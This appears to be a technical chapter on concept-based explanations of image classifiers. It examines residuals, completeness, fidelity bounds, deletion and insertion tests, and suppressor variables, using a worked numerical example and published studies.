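| Difference | −4 | 0 | −5.3 |

c2 makes the largest positive contribution to picture C, but it contributes just as much when the network is right, so it doesn't explain the low score. The residual accounts for most of the difference, which suggests looking for a missing concept.

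Selecting pictures by their true label includes pictures of the class that the network may have missed, but leaves out pictures that it wrongly assigned to the class. CRAFT therefore selects pictures by the network's prediction, and Fel, Picard and colleagues warn that keeping only correctly classified ones can hide biases. In one of their examples, a ResNet50 labelled an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. The two most influential concepts were dirt and ski pants, which people often wear when they shovel snow.

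## What the concepts leave out

The terms of an explanation add up to the right total only if they include the residual, and nobody knows what the residual stands for. Leaving it out ensures that every term belongs to a concept, but changes the total from 13 to 15 in the running example.

### The original and the reconstructed model

Most extraction methods drop the residual. Non-negative matrix factorisation, k-means, principal component analysis and sparse autoencoders all replace the features with an approximation built from the concepts. Kůr and colleagues describe each of these methods as an encoder, which turns features into concept amounts, and a decoder, which turns the amounts back into features. Passing the decoded features through the rest of the classifier gives a second classifier, called the reconstructed model, which is the one the contributions describe. In the running example,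 the decoded features are (11, 4, 0), which give a logit of 15 before the bias.

In ResNet-50 tests by Kůr and colleagues, the logit reconstructed with linear decoders typically differed from the original by about 6. If the other logits stayed the same, an error of 6 would change the odds of the class by a factor of about 400. However, the dictionaries in these tests had at most 50 concepts for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and a dictionary fitted to one class would probably do better.

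MCD and Interpretable Basis Decomposition keep the residual as a term in the explanation, which avoids introducing a second model, but this unnamed term can be the largest.

### Three meanings of completeness

Papers on concepts use "completeness" to mean additivity, weight coverage (η) or sufficiency. Weight coverage is the share of the squared length of w that the concepts span. Sufficiency means that the concepts retain enough information to recover the model's output.

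Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, measure sufficiency by trying to rebuild the prediction. They record how strongly each concept is present in each part of the input and set weak values to zero. A small neural network then learns to turn these values back into features, which the original model's remaining layers classify. The score is

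(accuracy from the concepts − chance accuracy) / (accuracy of the original model − chance accuracy).

Four concepts scored 0.97 for a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. Since chance is 50%, that score corresponds to an accuracy of about 89%.

One example shows how much a single missing concept can matter. A model receives several yes-or-no features, each of which is "yes" half the time, independently of the others. It outputs 1 if the number of yeses is odd and 0 if it is even. Someone who knows all but one of the features can only guess the output, so the score is 0. Adding the last feature raises the score to 1.

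The same example shows that sufficiency doesn't imply additivity, because the two features completely determine the output but their contributions don't add up to it. When both features are "yes", the output is 0, but switching on either one alone would give 1. Insertion therefore gives each feature a contribution of 1, for a total of 2.

A linear head has no such interactions, but some of the three properties can still hold without the others. Each row of the table changes one thing about the running example.

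| Case | Sum of the contributions | Do the concept amounts determine the logit? | η |
|---|---|---|---|
| c1 is the only concept, and the explanation includes the residual | 11 + 2 = 13, correct | No | 0.33 |
| The explanation omits the residual, but the third feature is always half the second | 8 + 7 = 15, should be 13 | Yes | 0.67 |
| The class weights are (1, 1, 0), and the explanation omits the residual | 8 + 7 = 15, correct | Yes | 1 |

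In the second row, knowing that the picture contains 8 units of c1 and 5 of c2 is enough to work out that the second feature is 4 and therefore that the third is 2, which gives the correct logit of 13. The concepts contain all the information needed to compute the logit, although their contributions add up to the wrong total.

With full coverage, as in the third row, the concept amounts determine the logit of one class but not the prediction. Suppose a rival class has weights (0, 1, 1). The feature vectors (11, 4, 2) and (11, 4, 20) contain the same amounts of both concepts, and the first class gets a logit of 15 for each. The rival gets 6 for the first vector and 24 for the second, so the prediction changes even though the concept amounts don't.

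The sufficiency score compares predictions with the true labels, so a rebuilt model that made as many mistakes as the original, but on different pictures, would still score 1. Kůr and colleagues therefore measure how well the concepts recover the original model's outputs.

### How large the error can be

Kůr and colleagues define five errors, each a root mean square over a set of inputs.

| Error | What it compares |
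|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | the features and the decoded features |
| Fidelity error | the outputs of the original and reconstructed models |
| Model completeness error | the original output and the best prediction of it that any function could make from the concept amounts |
| Additivity error | the reconstructed output and the sum of the contributions |
| Attribution error | the original output and the sum of the contributions |

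Both sums include the baseline, which is the reconstructed model's output when every concept amount is zero. Two chains of inequalities connect the errors:

model completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

attribution error ≤ fidelity error + additivity error

The first inequality holds because the reconstructed model is one way of predicting the output from the concept amounts, so the best way must do at least as well. In the next inequality, L is the Lipschitz constant of the layers after the features, which is the most the output can change per unit change in the features. For a single logit from a linear layer, L is |w|. The second chain holds because the combined size of two successive errors is at most the sum of their sizes.

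If the decoder and the head are both linear apart from constants, the additivity error is zero. The attribution error then equals the fidelity error, so any error in the total comes from the reconstruction.

In the running example, |w| = √3 ≈ 1.73. If the decoded features differ from the true ones by a vector of length 2 in every picture, the fidelity error is at most 1.73 × 2 = 3.46. It reaches this limit only if that vector always points along w or directly against it. The vector that the two concepts miss in the running example, (0, 0, 2), changes the logit by 2, while (1.41, −1.41, 0), which has the same length, would not change it.

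In the ResNet-50 tests, the fidelity error over all the logits was about a quarter of its bound when the researchers reconstructed the features just before the final layer, and about a tenth when they did so at each grid position, before pooling. Kůr and colleagues explain that the reconstruction errors lay mostly in directions the classifier is insensitive to, and that errors at different positions partly cancelled in the average. The ratios barely depended on the extraction method or the number of concepts. The bound is therefore safe but pessimistic, and a user who can run both models would do better to measure the fidelity error directly.

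The researchers also tried to predict the outputs more accurately from the concept amounts, but the functions they fitted reduced the error by at most about 9%. Cases like the second row of the earlier table, where what the reconstruction lost can be inferred from the concepts, therefore seem to account for only a small part of the error, though a more powerful function might have recovered more.

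For non-linear decoders, Kůr and colleagues bound the additivity error by how fast the gradient changes as the concept amounts change. The bound is of little practical use so far, because the limit it gave on the attribution error was hundreds of times larger than the error itself. With occlusion, the attribution error was sometimes smaller than the fidelity error because the additivity error partly cancelled the fidelity error. Contributions that add up to nearly the original logit are therefore only weak evidence that each contribution is right.

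### Why probabilities do not add up

The additivity error is zero for logits but generally not for probabilities, because softmax is not linear. Suppose the only other class in the running example is the rival with weights (1, 0, 0) and the same bias. The margin between the classes is 2, with contributions of 0 from c1, 4 from c2 and −2 from the residual. The probability of the first class is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88. With no features, it would be 0.5.

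| Rule | Start | c1 | c2 | Residual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.50 | 0 | 0.48 | −0.38 | 0.60 |
| Occlusion | 0.50 | 0 | 0.76 | −0.10 | 1.16 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.50 | 0 | 0.42 | −0.21 | 0.71 |

None of the totals equals 0.88, and the occlusion total isn't a possible probability. The error comes entirely from softmax, since the explanation includes the residual and the reconstruction is perfect. Softmax is flatter where its output is near 0 or 1 than in the middle, so the effect of adding or removing a concept depends on what else is present.

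### Names and the size of the residual

Requiring every concept to have a name people understand makes it harder to cover the whole score. In 2018, Zhou and colleagues had 660 labelled objects and parts to choose from, and the residual still averaged 65.9% for ResNet50's scene classes. They conclude that the concepts in their explanations don't account for most of the network's behaviour.

The percentage could mean two things, but either way a large part is not attributed to any named concept. If it is a share of the score, like the 40.2% for the living room picture, the concepts account for about a third of the score on average. But Zhou and colleagues also call it the magnitude of the residual, which suggests its length relative to w. In that case, the concepts would cover up to 57% of the squared length (1 − 0.659² = 0.57).

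Some of the residual may belong to concepts in the dictionary. The method uses only a few concepts per class, and because it doesn't allow negative coefficients, it leaves out any concept whose absence counts in favour of the class. A larger dictionary would help with missing concepts, but Zhou and colleagues warn that the residual might never approach zero, because a network may use visual features that match no human concept.

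A small residual would not prove that the concept labels are correct. ResNet50's final feature space has 2,048 dimensions, so any 2,048 linearly independent directions can reproduce every weight vector exactly if negative coefficients are allowed, even if their labels are random.

### Choosing the names first

Language-Anchored Decomposition (Akash et al., 2026) doesn't need hand-labelled images. It works on a frozen classifier, meaning one whose weights stay fixed.

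1. A language model proposes 25 short visual descriptions for each class, such as "maple neck" and "tuning pegs" for an electric guitar. Filters remove vague terms, near-duplicates and descriptions that repeat the class name.
2. CLIP, a model that compares pictures with text, estimates where each description applies. The method draws a small red circle at one grid position after another and measures how well each circled picture matches the description.
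3. The method treats these similarities as the concept amounts and looks for the non-negative directions that best reconstruct the classifier's features from them. Ordinary non-negative matrix factorisation would learn both the amounts and the directions.
4. For a new picture, the directions stay fixed, and a non-negative fit to the classifier's features gives the amounts.

The last step doesn't use CLIP, so nothing in that step ensures that the "maple neck" direction responds to guitar necks. In the examples that Akash and colleagues show, the direction does respond to necks, whereas the leading concept from a method that doesn't name its concepts highlights different parts of the guitar in different pictures.

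The reconstructed features led to the same top prediction as the original ones, with an agreement of 1.000, on 500 ImageNet classes with a ResNet34 and on 364 scene categories with a ResNet50. This figure is not comparable to the residual of 65.9%, because agreement only requires the same class to stay on top. In the running example, dropping the residual changes the logit from 13 to 15 and leaves the rival's at 11, so the top prediction stays the same even though the score is wrong.

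Agreement may also be easy to achieve here. The method learns a separate set of directions from each class's own pictures, and the classifier would probably label almost any non-negative mixture of guitar directions as a guitar. Unnamed directions from ordinary factorisation of the same features also reached an agreement of 1.000. Raising the number of named concepts from 10 to 100 recovered little of what the reconstruction misses, reducing its mean squared error only from 1.48 to 1.38, while agreement stayed at 1.000 throughout.

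Akash and colleagues also test whether adding the most important concepts restores a prediction and whether removing them spoils it. The table shows both scores for ImageNet, and higher is better for each.

| Method | Named concepts | Adding concepts | Removing concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-Anchored Decomposition | Yes | 0.973 | 0.902 |
| FACE | No | 0.952 | 0.939 |
| CRAFT | No | 0.918 | 0.808 |
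| ICE | No | 0.907 | 0.545 |

Using named concepts therefore worsens results only slightly on these measures. FACE does better on removal. Akash and colleagues say this is because it can use any direction that affects the decision, including ones people cannot interpret.

The percentages beside the concept names in the example explanations measure each concept's share in reconstructing the features. The formula doesn't include the class weights, so a concept could have a high percentage and add nothing to the logit.

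### Building the concepts into the model

*FaCT* closes the gap between the two models by changing the classifier. It inserts a sparse autoencoder at a chosen layer and passes only the decoded features to the later layers. The reconstructed model now makes the predictions, so its explanations need no residual.

B-cos networks make it possible to divide the logit exactly among the concepts even when several layers follow them. A B-cos layer has no bias, and it multiplies each neuron's weighted sum by a power of the cosine between the input and the neuron's weights. For any one picture, the layer therefore acts like an ordinary matrix, and multiplying the matrices of successive layers gives one weight per concept and position. The autoencoder has no biases either, because a bias would add an amount that belongs to no concept.

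These weights change with the picture, so a concept's exact contribution can differ from the effect of removing it. Take a single B-cos neuron with weights (0.6, 0.8) that multiplies its weighted sum by the first power of the cosine. If the concept amounts are 3 and 4, the cosine is 1 and the output of 5 divides into contributions of 1.8 and 3.2. Without the second concept, the weighted sum is 1.8 and the cosine falls to 0.6, so the output is 1.08. Removing the second concept therefore lowers the output by 3.92, although its contribution was 3.2.

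Adding the autoencoder to a B-cos network reduced its ImageNet accuracy by less than 3% across three architectures and several layers. Processing 50,000 pictures took 108 to 112 seconds instead of 104. Models that used more concepts per picture were more accurate but gave longer explanations, and earlier layers needed more concepts to reach the same accuracy.

A complete sum can also include concepts that are hard to understand. At early layers, a few concepts were active in every picture, and accuracy fell sharply without them. The researchers suspect that these concepts represent average features, which the autoencoder needs for every reconstruction. Participants in a user study also rated some of the concepts as hard to interpret. *FaCT* leaves open whether a model without such concepts could perform as well.

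The method's main limitation is that it cannot explain an ordinary classifier already in use. The owner of a standard ResNet-50 would have to replace it with a B-cos network and an autoencoder, and the explanations would apply to the replacement. Even someone who already uses a B-cos network would get a model that classifies some pictures differently. The drop in accuracy may understate how many pictures are affected, because new correct answers offset some of the new errors. If the old model made a serious mistake, the new one might not repeat it, or might repeat it for a different reason.

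## Testing contributions by removing concepts

If a concept adds 8 to a logit, removing it should lower the logit by 8. So researchers test explanations by removing concepts one at a time, starting with the one the explanation ranks highest, and recording how fast the logit or the accuracy falls.

Researchers can remove a concept in feature space by setting its amount to zero and recomputing the layers that follow. If the only layer that follows is a linear classifier, this subtracts exactly the concept's contribution from the score, so the result is known in advance. They can also remove the concept from the image by painting over the region where it appears and running the whole network again. The result of this test isn't known in advance, but painting over a region usually removes more than one concept.

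### Three tests with a guaranteed winner

Fel and colleagues adapted three tests from pixels to concepts.

- C-Deletion sets the concept amounts to zero, most important first, and records the model's output after each step. The score is the area under this curve, and lower is better.
- C-Insertion starts with every amount at zero and restores the concepts, most important first. Here a larger area is better.
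- C-μFidelity removes random groups of m concepts. The score is the correlation between the drop in the output and the summed importance of the removed concepts.

In the last layer, ranking concepts by their contribution to the logit provably gives the best possible result on all three tests. Gradient-times-input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE all achieve this result because they rank the concepts in that same order.

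Their proof for deletion uses matroid theory, which covers problems where always taking the largest remaining item is optimal. A shorter argument is enough at a linear head. Removing a set S of concepts leaves a logit of

b + (sum of all contributions) − (sum of the contributions in S).

After k concepts are removed, the logit is lowest if those concepts had the k largest contributions. Removing concepts in order from largest to smallest contribution therefore gives the lowest possible logit after every step, and so the smallest area.

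The table shows the running example with a bias of zero and the residual treated as a third concept.

| Order of removal | Start | After one | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By contribution: c1, c2, residual | 13 | 5 | −2 | 0 |
| By saliency: c2, c1, residual | 13 | 6 | −2 | 0 |
| Reversed: residual, c2, c1 | 13 | 15 | 8 | 0 |

Sobol indices happen to give the best order here, but they can fail to do so when some contributions are negative. In picture C, c1, c2 and the residual contribute −3, 7 and −6. Squaring removes the signs, so the Sobol order is c2, residual, c1. The logit is −3 after two removals in this order, compared with −6 when concepts are removed from the highest contribution to the lowest.

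With a linear head, the concepts that insertion has restored after k steps are the same ones that deletion has removed, so the two logits always add up to the full logit plus the bias. Each test's result therefore determines the other's, and insertion needs no separate proof.

In C-μFidelity, removing a group of concepts lowers the logit by the sum of their contributions, so the contributions have a correlation of exactly 1. Any measure that equals the contribution times a positive number plus a constant, such as RISE, also has a correlation of 1, because every group is the same size and the constant adds the same amount to each. If the test mixed groups of one and two concepts in the running example, RISE's correlation would fall to 0.80.

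### Any set of concepts can pass

The deletion proof assumes only one thing about the concepts, which is that their contributions add up. Below are four ways to divide the same feature vector for the same class.

| Concepts | Contributions, with the residual last | Logit after the first removal |
|---|---|---|
| c1 and c2 | 8, 7, −2 | 5 |
| Single neurons | 11, 4, −2 (no residual) | 2 |
| One direction along w | 13, 0 | 0 |
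| c1 and a direction 10° away from it | −11.7, 26.7, −2 | −13.7 |

In every row, ranking concepts by contribution gives the best score possible for that concept set. The steepest fall comes from the nearly parallel pair, whose large contributions mostly cancel. Removing the second concept in the pair leaves the feature vector (−11.7, 0, 2), which a ReLU cannot output. The direction along w accounts for the whole logit in one step but does not explain it. Comparing deletion curves across concept sets can therefore favour the worse set.

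*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in concept bottleneck models, which first compute the amounts of named concepts and then predict from those amounts alone. Good predictions don't show that the concepts mean what their names suggest, because a final linear layer can predict accurately even with random concept directions if the concept layer is wide enough.

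The guarantee makes the test useful for finding bugs, since a ranking by contribution that does worse than another ranking at the last layer must come from faulty code. At earlier layers, where the guarantee doesn't apply, the tests are useful for comparing importance measures. Fel and colleagues tried eight measures at successive blocks of a ResNet50, on ten ImageNet classes. On all three tests, the results were better towards the end of the network.

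The theorem also concerns only one class's logit, whereas many papers plot accuracy, which depends on the other classes' logits too. An accuracy curve can therefore make a correct ranking of logit contributions look poor. For example, when the rival class has weights (1, 0, 0), removing c1, which has the largest contribution, leaves the prediction unchanged, while removing c2 changes it. With two classes, ranking concepts by their contribution to the margin between the two logits causes an error in the fewest removals.

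### MCD's test with painted-over regions

Vielhaben and colleagues tested MCD in the image with the same ten ImageNet classes, retrained ResNet50 and numbers of concepts that they used to compare weight coverage. The test had four steps for each picture.

1. Assign every position to the concept with the highest value in its activation map, counting the residual as a candidate.
2. Pool each concept's relevance heatmap over its own region to get a score for the region.
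3. Paint over the regions one at a time, highest score first, but never the residual's region. A classical inpainting algorithm fills each gap from its surroundings.
4. Classify the picture after each removal.

They plotted mean accuracy against the fraction of pixels removed. Earlier versions of the test did not, which made it hard to compare methods that produce large regions with methods that produce small ones. They filled the removed regions by inpainting instead of using grey patches, to keep the images closer to those the network was trained on. They left out the opposite test, which adds concepts one by one to an empty image, because inpainting would have to generate most of the image.

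The results are curves, with no summary score. With principal components and with the orthogonal version of MCD, accuracy stopped falling after the first removal. Among the other methods, sparse subspace clustering produced the sharpest fall, ahead of k-means and ACE. Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that the concepts found by sparse subspace clustering are the most faithful.

A single concept that covered the whole object would do even better. Its region would contain nearly all the evidence for the class, so removing it would make accuracy collapse at once, but the explanation would be no more informative than an ordinary heatmap. Vielhaben and colleagues therefore also require that the sharp fall in accuracy not all happen at the first removal. They reject the two orthogonal methods for this reason. In a picture of a golden retriever, those methods put the head and the fur into one region,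 while sparse subspace clustering separated them. Four of its five concepts contributed notably, compared with only one for each orthogonal method.

The extra requirement is sensible, but it means we can't pick the best method from the curve alone. Nobody has specified how much of the curve's fall the first concept is allowed to cause, so readers could disagree about whether a method with two broad concepts passes.

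The way the test draws regions may also have put principal components at a disadvantage. Each class had about 147 of them, and the test assigned each position to the strongest one. Suppose a position has 10 units of the first component and 3 units of each of 20 others. The others together form a vector of length 13.4, but the first component still gets the position because each of the others is weaker on its own. If this happened across the object, the test would draw one large region even though the features contained finer distinctions. A subspace with many dimensions doesn't have this problem.

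ACE was at a different disadvantage because it has no relevance score for individual pictures. The test instead removed its concepts in the order of their TCAV scores for the class, which provide little basis for ranking at the last layer. ACE's slower fall could therefore be due to a poor removal order as much as to poor concepts.

### Deleting and revealing segments

Grobrügge and colleagues ran both deletion and insertion tests on HU-MCD, which builds its concepts from outlined segments. They used 50 validation pictures from each of the same ten classes. They assigned each segment to the concept most active in it and excluded segments that matched the residual best. A concept's score in a picture was the average relevance of its segments there.

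HU-MCD did better than MCD, ACE and a random order in both tests. These results are also published as curves, so there is no single number for the size of the advantage. Insertion was harder than deletion because the network starts with a fully hidden picture, and ACE was close to random on insertion. As the test went on, the gap between HU-MCD and MCD narrowed, and in places the two were about equal.

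Part of HU-MCD's lead may arise because the early steps of the insertion test resemble the conditions under which HU-MCD scores segments. In those steps, the network receives only a few segments of the image, whereas MCD's scores come from the whole image.

Both studies also limited which concepts they removed. Grobrügge and colleagues used only concepts present in at least 75% of the pictures. For each method, Vielhaben and colleagues removed no more concepts than it had for its smallest class. These rules make the averages comparable but exclude rare concepts, including rare shortcuts, which are often what people most want to find.

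### Exact contributions against approximations

*FaCT* runs its deletion test in feature space, but the outcome is not guaranteed, because in B-cos networks a concept's contribution can differ from the effect of removing it. The paper compares rankings of concepts by exact contribution, by saliency and by Sobol index. The test used 8 pictures from each of 50 random ImageNet classes and covered several layers of a DenseNet-121 and a ResNet-50. All three rankings used the same concepts from the same layer, so differences between the curves came only from the importance measure.

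Removing concepts in order of their exact contribution lowered the top logit and the accuracy fastest. The advantage was largest at early layers, where more non-linear steps follow.

One reason for caution is that the methods used for comparison were weak. Each layer had 8,192 or 16,384 concepts, but at most 32 were active at any position. Saliency uses only the gradient, so it can rank a concept highly even when it is absent from the picture and removing it changes nothing. The Sobol indices were estimated more roughly than usual. CRAFT uses 32 sampling designs for its few concepts per class, but the researchers had enough compute for only 4, which still took more than 32,000 runs per picture. Gradient-times-input would have taken little compute and probably been a stronger baseline, since it gives absent concepts a score of zero.

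At early layers, accuracy collapsed after only a few removals because concepts active in every picture ranked near the top. If these concepts represent average features, removing them leaves features unlike any the network normally produces, so the collapse may have little to do with evidence for a particular class. A second test, which did not allow these concepts to be removed, is more convincing. The collapse disappeared, and removing concepts by their exact contributions still made accuracy fall fastest.

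### Tests with random concepts

A comparison with random concepts asks whether the concepts themselves matter, which a comparison of rankings cannot do. Zhu and Luo made one for their dictionary shared by several vision models. They trained a linear ImageNet classifier on each model's features, replaced the features with the dictionary's reconstruction, and ranked the concepts by their contribution to the logit of the correct class. They then either kept only the top k concepts or removed them:

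sufficiency = (full logit − logit from the top k alone) / |full logit|

comprehensiveness = (full logit − logit without the top k) / |full logit|

A lower sufficiency score is better, as is a higher comprehensiveness score. Sufficiency here is a difference in the logit, unlike Yeh and colleagues' measure, which is based on accuracy.

With a bias of zero, the running example gives:

| k | Logit from the top k | Logit without them | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
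|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 15 | −2 | −0.15 | 1.15 |

The values can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, as they did in the experiments, because the omitted concepts may count against the class. In each row, the two scores add up to 1. A bias would change that total, but the total still would not depend on k. With a linear head, one score therefore determines the other, so good results on both are not separate evidence.

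Checking whether the prediction stays the same is a more independent test, because it involves all the classes. Keeping only ten shared concepts gave the same predicted class as the full dictionary for 62 to 88% of pictures, depending on the model. When those ten were removed instead, the prediction still agreed for 26 to 48% of pictures. This is far above chance with a thousand classes, so the remaining concepts also held a good deal of evidence.

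The learned dictionary beat a dictionary of random orthogonal directions on both logit scores. This shows that the learned dictionary concentrates the logit in fewer terms. A feature vector usually spreads thinly across random directions, so their top ten would account for little of the logit even though the full sum is just as exact. The result is less direct evidence for Zhu and Luo's conclusion that the concepts faithfully explain the predictions. Principal components or single neurons would be harder controls to beat. The comparison also uses reconstructed features throughout, which lose about 40% of the variation in the originals.

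Shi and colleagues used a different control when testing their concept bottleneck model, which compares concepts in a picture with concepts in a class name. They strengthened concepts instead of removing them, raising the amount of every concept labelled as present in each test picture. For the control, they shuffled the labels and repeated the edit. The shuffle didn't change how many concepts were edited per picture or how often each concept occurred overall.

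| Accuracy | ImageNet | CUB (bird species) |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 81.74% | 76.46% |
| Labelled concepts strengthened | 87.06% | 83.16% |
| Shuffled labels | 81.08% | 53.54% |

On ImageNet, the edit corrected 41% of the errors and changed 2.7% of the correct predictions. On the bird dataset, it corrected 61% and changed 9.9%. The shuffled edits barely affected the ImageNet classifier but badly damaged the bird classifier, so a control result on one dataset is weak evidence about another.

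The benefit therefore depends on which concepts receive the boost. But the labels may have revealed the picture's class. For the training pictures, an object detector searched only for concepts listed for the picture's true class. If the test labels were made the same way, a picture of a junco would have had only junco concepts strengthened. Shuffling removes this hint along with the meaning of the concepts, so the control can't show which loss removed the benefit. Labels from a detector that searched for every concept in every picture would avoid the problem.

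Shi and colleagues' model labelled a picture "barbershop" because of the concept "a sign that says barbershop", although the picture contained no such sign. Setting that concept to zero for the class corrected the prediction. Removing a concept this way is useful for tracing an individual error, but one chosen example can't show how often it works.

### What painting over a region really removes

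A region corresponds only roughly to a concept, as the 2 × 2 grid from the section on heatmaps shows. By activation, the top two positions belong to c1, the bottom left to c2 and the bottom right to the residual. Suppose that painting over a position turned its feature vector into zeros.

| Region removed | Contribution of the concept | Actual drop in the logit |
|---|---|---|
| c1: top left and top right | 8 | 9.75 |
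| c2: bottom left | 7 | 5 |

Neither drop matches the concept's contribution. Removing the top right position to test c1 also removes the part of c2 there, while removing c2's own region leaves that part in place. Concepts are even harder to remove separately in real images, because each grid position reflects a large part of the picture, so painting over a wheel also changes the features of the car door next to it.

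The order in which concepts are removed depends on whether each concept's heatmap is summed or averaged over its region. With sums, c1 is removed first because it has 32 to c2's 21, but with averages, c2 is removed first because it has 21 to c1's 16. Averages suit a plot against the fraction of removed pixels because they favour regions with a lot of evidence per pixel, but they don't rank concepts by their contribution to the logit.

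The filling causes its own problems. A flat colour is unlike anything in a photograph, and few colours are neutral to a network. The gap also keeps the shape of what was removed, so a grey disc where a tyre used to be may still look like a tyre. Inpainting gives more natural pictures, but Grobrügge and colleagues warn that it may restore what the test was supposed to hide. If the algorithm fills a small hole in a zebra from the fur around it, the stripes may come back. It would restore them less well in a large hole, so the same concept could seem unimportant in small patches and important in big ones.

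Removing a large region also lowers accuracy, whatever the region contains. Plotting accuracy against the number of pixels removed helps, but some pixels matter more than others. Objects tend to be near the middle of ImageNet pictures, so a method with large central regions could do well without finding any meaningful concept. Training on combined images may also help the retrained ResNet50 cope with missing parts, and its curve may fall more slowly for that reason alone.

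When the regions come from a concept's own activation map, the test also depends on the map's accuracy. If the map shows the concept in the wrong place, the test removes the wrong pixels. A small drop could then mean either that the concept is unimportant or that the map is wrong. A large drop is also ambiguous, because a blurred map may cover evidence that belongs to something else.

Some concepts also have no region of their own. In one example from *FaCT*, a "yellow" concept provides 4.3% of the logit for a school bus. Painting over everything yellow would remove most of the bus, so recolouring the bus would be a better test. *ConceptScope* (2025) argues that HU-MCD's segments mainly yield objects and backgrounds, such as "airplane", "airplane tail" and "sky", and that the method works poorly for textures, colours and subtypes. *ConceptScope*'s own concepts, which come from a sparse autoencoder,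 include "landing" and "flying", which can't be isolated in a patch of pixels.

### Controls that help

Most of these problems have a partial remedy.

| Control | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| Remove the same concepts in random order | The order made no difference |
| Remove random regions of similar size, shape and position | Any loss of pixels would have had the same effect |
| Use random directions, principal components and neurons as concepts | Any division of the features would have done as well |
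| Give every importance measure the same concepts | Better concepts explain the advantage of one measure |
| Use the same independently drawn regions for every method | One method gained from the shape of its regions |
| Repeat the test with several kinds of filling | The filling caused the drop or hid it |
| Leave concepts that are active in every picture in place | The test mainly broke the network |
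| Remove the whole object in one step | A single broad concept explains the sharp fall |

Comparison with random regions is especially informative for image tests. In the 2 × 2 example, removing the bottom left position lowers the logit by 5, but removing a position at random lowers it by 3.25 on average. Only the difference of 1.75 is evidence that the bottom left position matters more than an average one. Vielhaben and colleagues compared concept methods only with one another, and the random order used by Grobrügge and colleagues does not show what removing the same number of unrelated pixels would do.

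Researchers could test the size of each drop as well as the order. The class activation map predicts how much the logit should fall if a region's features become zero. Running the network on the painted-over picture gives the actual fall, and running it on the filling alone shows how much new evidence the filling added. Suppose the map predicts a fall of 5 and the logit falls by 9. A ranking test would record only that the accuracy went down, but comparing the two falls shows an extra 4, which could come from changes in neighbouring positions or from the filling. The features at each position would show which.

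## Whether a contribution shows what the model uses

Suppose a concept contributes 8 to a picture's "zebra" logit, and the pictures in which the concept is strongest all show stripes. It is tempting to conclude that the network recognised the zebra by its stripes. That conclusion rests on four assumptions:

- The contributions add up to the logit.
- Among the many ways to split the logit, this one is right.
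- The concept's subspace carries stripes and little else.
- Stripes in the picture produced the activation.

At a linear head, additivity follows from arithmetic if the explanation includes the residual and the bias. An exact sum is not evidence for the other assumptions, which need evidence of their own.

The choice of split is the easiest of these to defend. In the running example, c1 contributes 8 if we split the feature vector and 2.75 if we split the weights. Someone who prefers the 8 can defend it as the amount the logit would fall if we removed the c1 part from the features and left everything else the same. This is a good defense when the parts can vary separately, but features often vary together.

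### A feature that cancels noise

A suppressor variable is a feature that has no relation to the class but still improves the prediction, because it cancels noise in another feature. For example, suppose neuron 1 responds to stripes and bright light, while neuron 2 responds only to bright light. Zebra and horse pictures are equally often dim and bright, so brightness gives no information about the animal. The zebra weights are (1, −1), and the horse logit is always 2.

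| Picture | Stripes | Brightness | Feature vector | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Zebra logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra, dim | 4 | 1 | (5, 1) | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| Zebra, bright | 4 | 9 | (13, 9) | 13 | −9 | 4 |
| Horse, dim | 0 | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Horse, bright | 0 | 9 | (9, 9) | 9 | −9 | 0 |

The network gets all four pictures right, and the zebra's logit is 4 in either light. But neuron 2, which detects bright light, has as large a weight as neuron 1 and contributes −9 to the bright zebra's logit. Someone who knew what neuron 2 detects might wrongly conclude from this that the network treats bright light as evidence against zebras.

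*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes this problem for brain recordings, where researchers often read a classifier's weights as a map of the regions involved. A surgeon who relied on such a map could cut in the wrong place. In one of the paper's examples, two experimental conditions differ only in the first of two channels. The first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition, and the second has 0.04. The best linear classifier reaches 0.92 by giving the second channel twice the weight of the first.

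To fix this, they multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the features, which gives each feature's covariance with the classifier's output. In the table, neuron 1 has a covariance of 4 with the zebra logit and neuron 2 has a covariance of 0. These covariances show which features rise and fall with the score, but they don't split any one picture's score into contributions from the features.

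Concept methods have another way out, because their directions need not follow the neuron axes. Bright light raises both neurons equally, so it adds to the features along (1, 1), while stripes add along (1, 0). With these two directions as the concepts, the bright zebra's logit of 4 splits as follows:

| Method | Stripes | Brightness |
|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | 13 | −9 |
| Splitting φ | 4 | 0 |
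| Splitting w | 26 | −22 |

Splitting φ gives the sensible answer, because (1, 1) is at right angles to w. Splitting w makes the problem worse. But a method first has to find the direction (1, 1), and the data may not be enough to identify it. Non-negative matrix factorisation could return either (1, 0) and (1, 1) or the two neuron axes, since both pairs reconstruct all four pictures exactly without negative amounts. The contribution of "brightness" would be 0 or −9, depending on which pair it found.

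### In what sense the model uses a suppressor

The network uses neuron 2 in its computation. If we set neuron 2 to zero, the bright horse gets a zebra logit of 9 and the network misclassifies it. But if we photograph the same horse in brighter light, both neurons' activations rise together and the logit doesn't change. So the network uses neuron 2 to correct neuron 1 and does not use brightness as evidence about the animal.

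Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that cases like this call into question the idea of a model "using a feature". They suggest that lighting, weather and objects that block the view could all be suppressors in image classification. The distinction matters most when people audit a model. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, give the example of a disease that is equally common in both sexes, and a blood marker whose normal level differs between them. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex from the measured level. A clinician who sees that sex has a large influence on the model's output may wrongly conclude that it is a risk factor or, knowing that it isn't, may distrust a good model.

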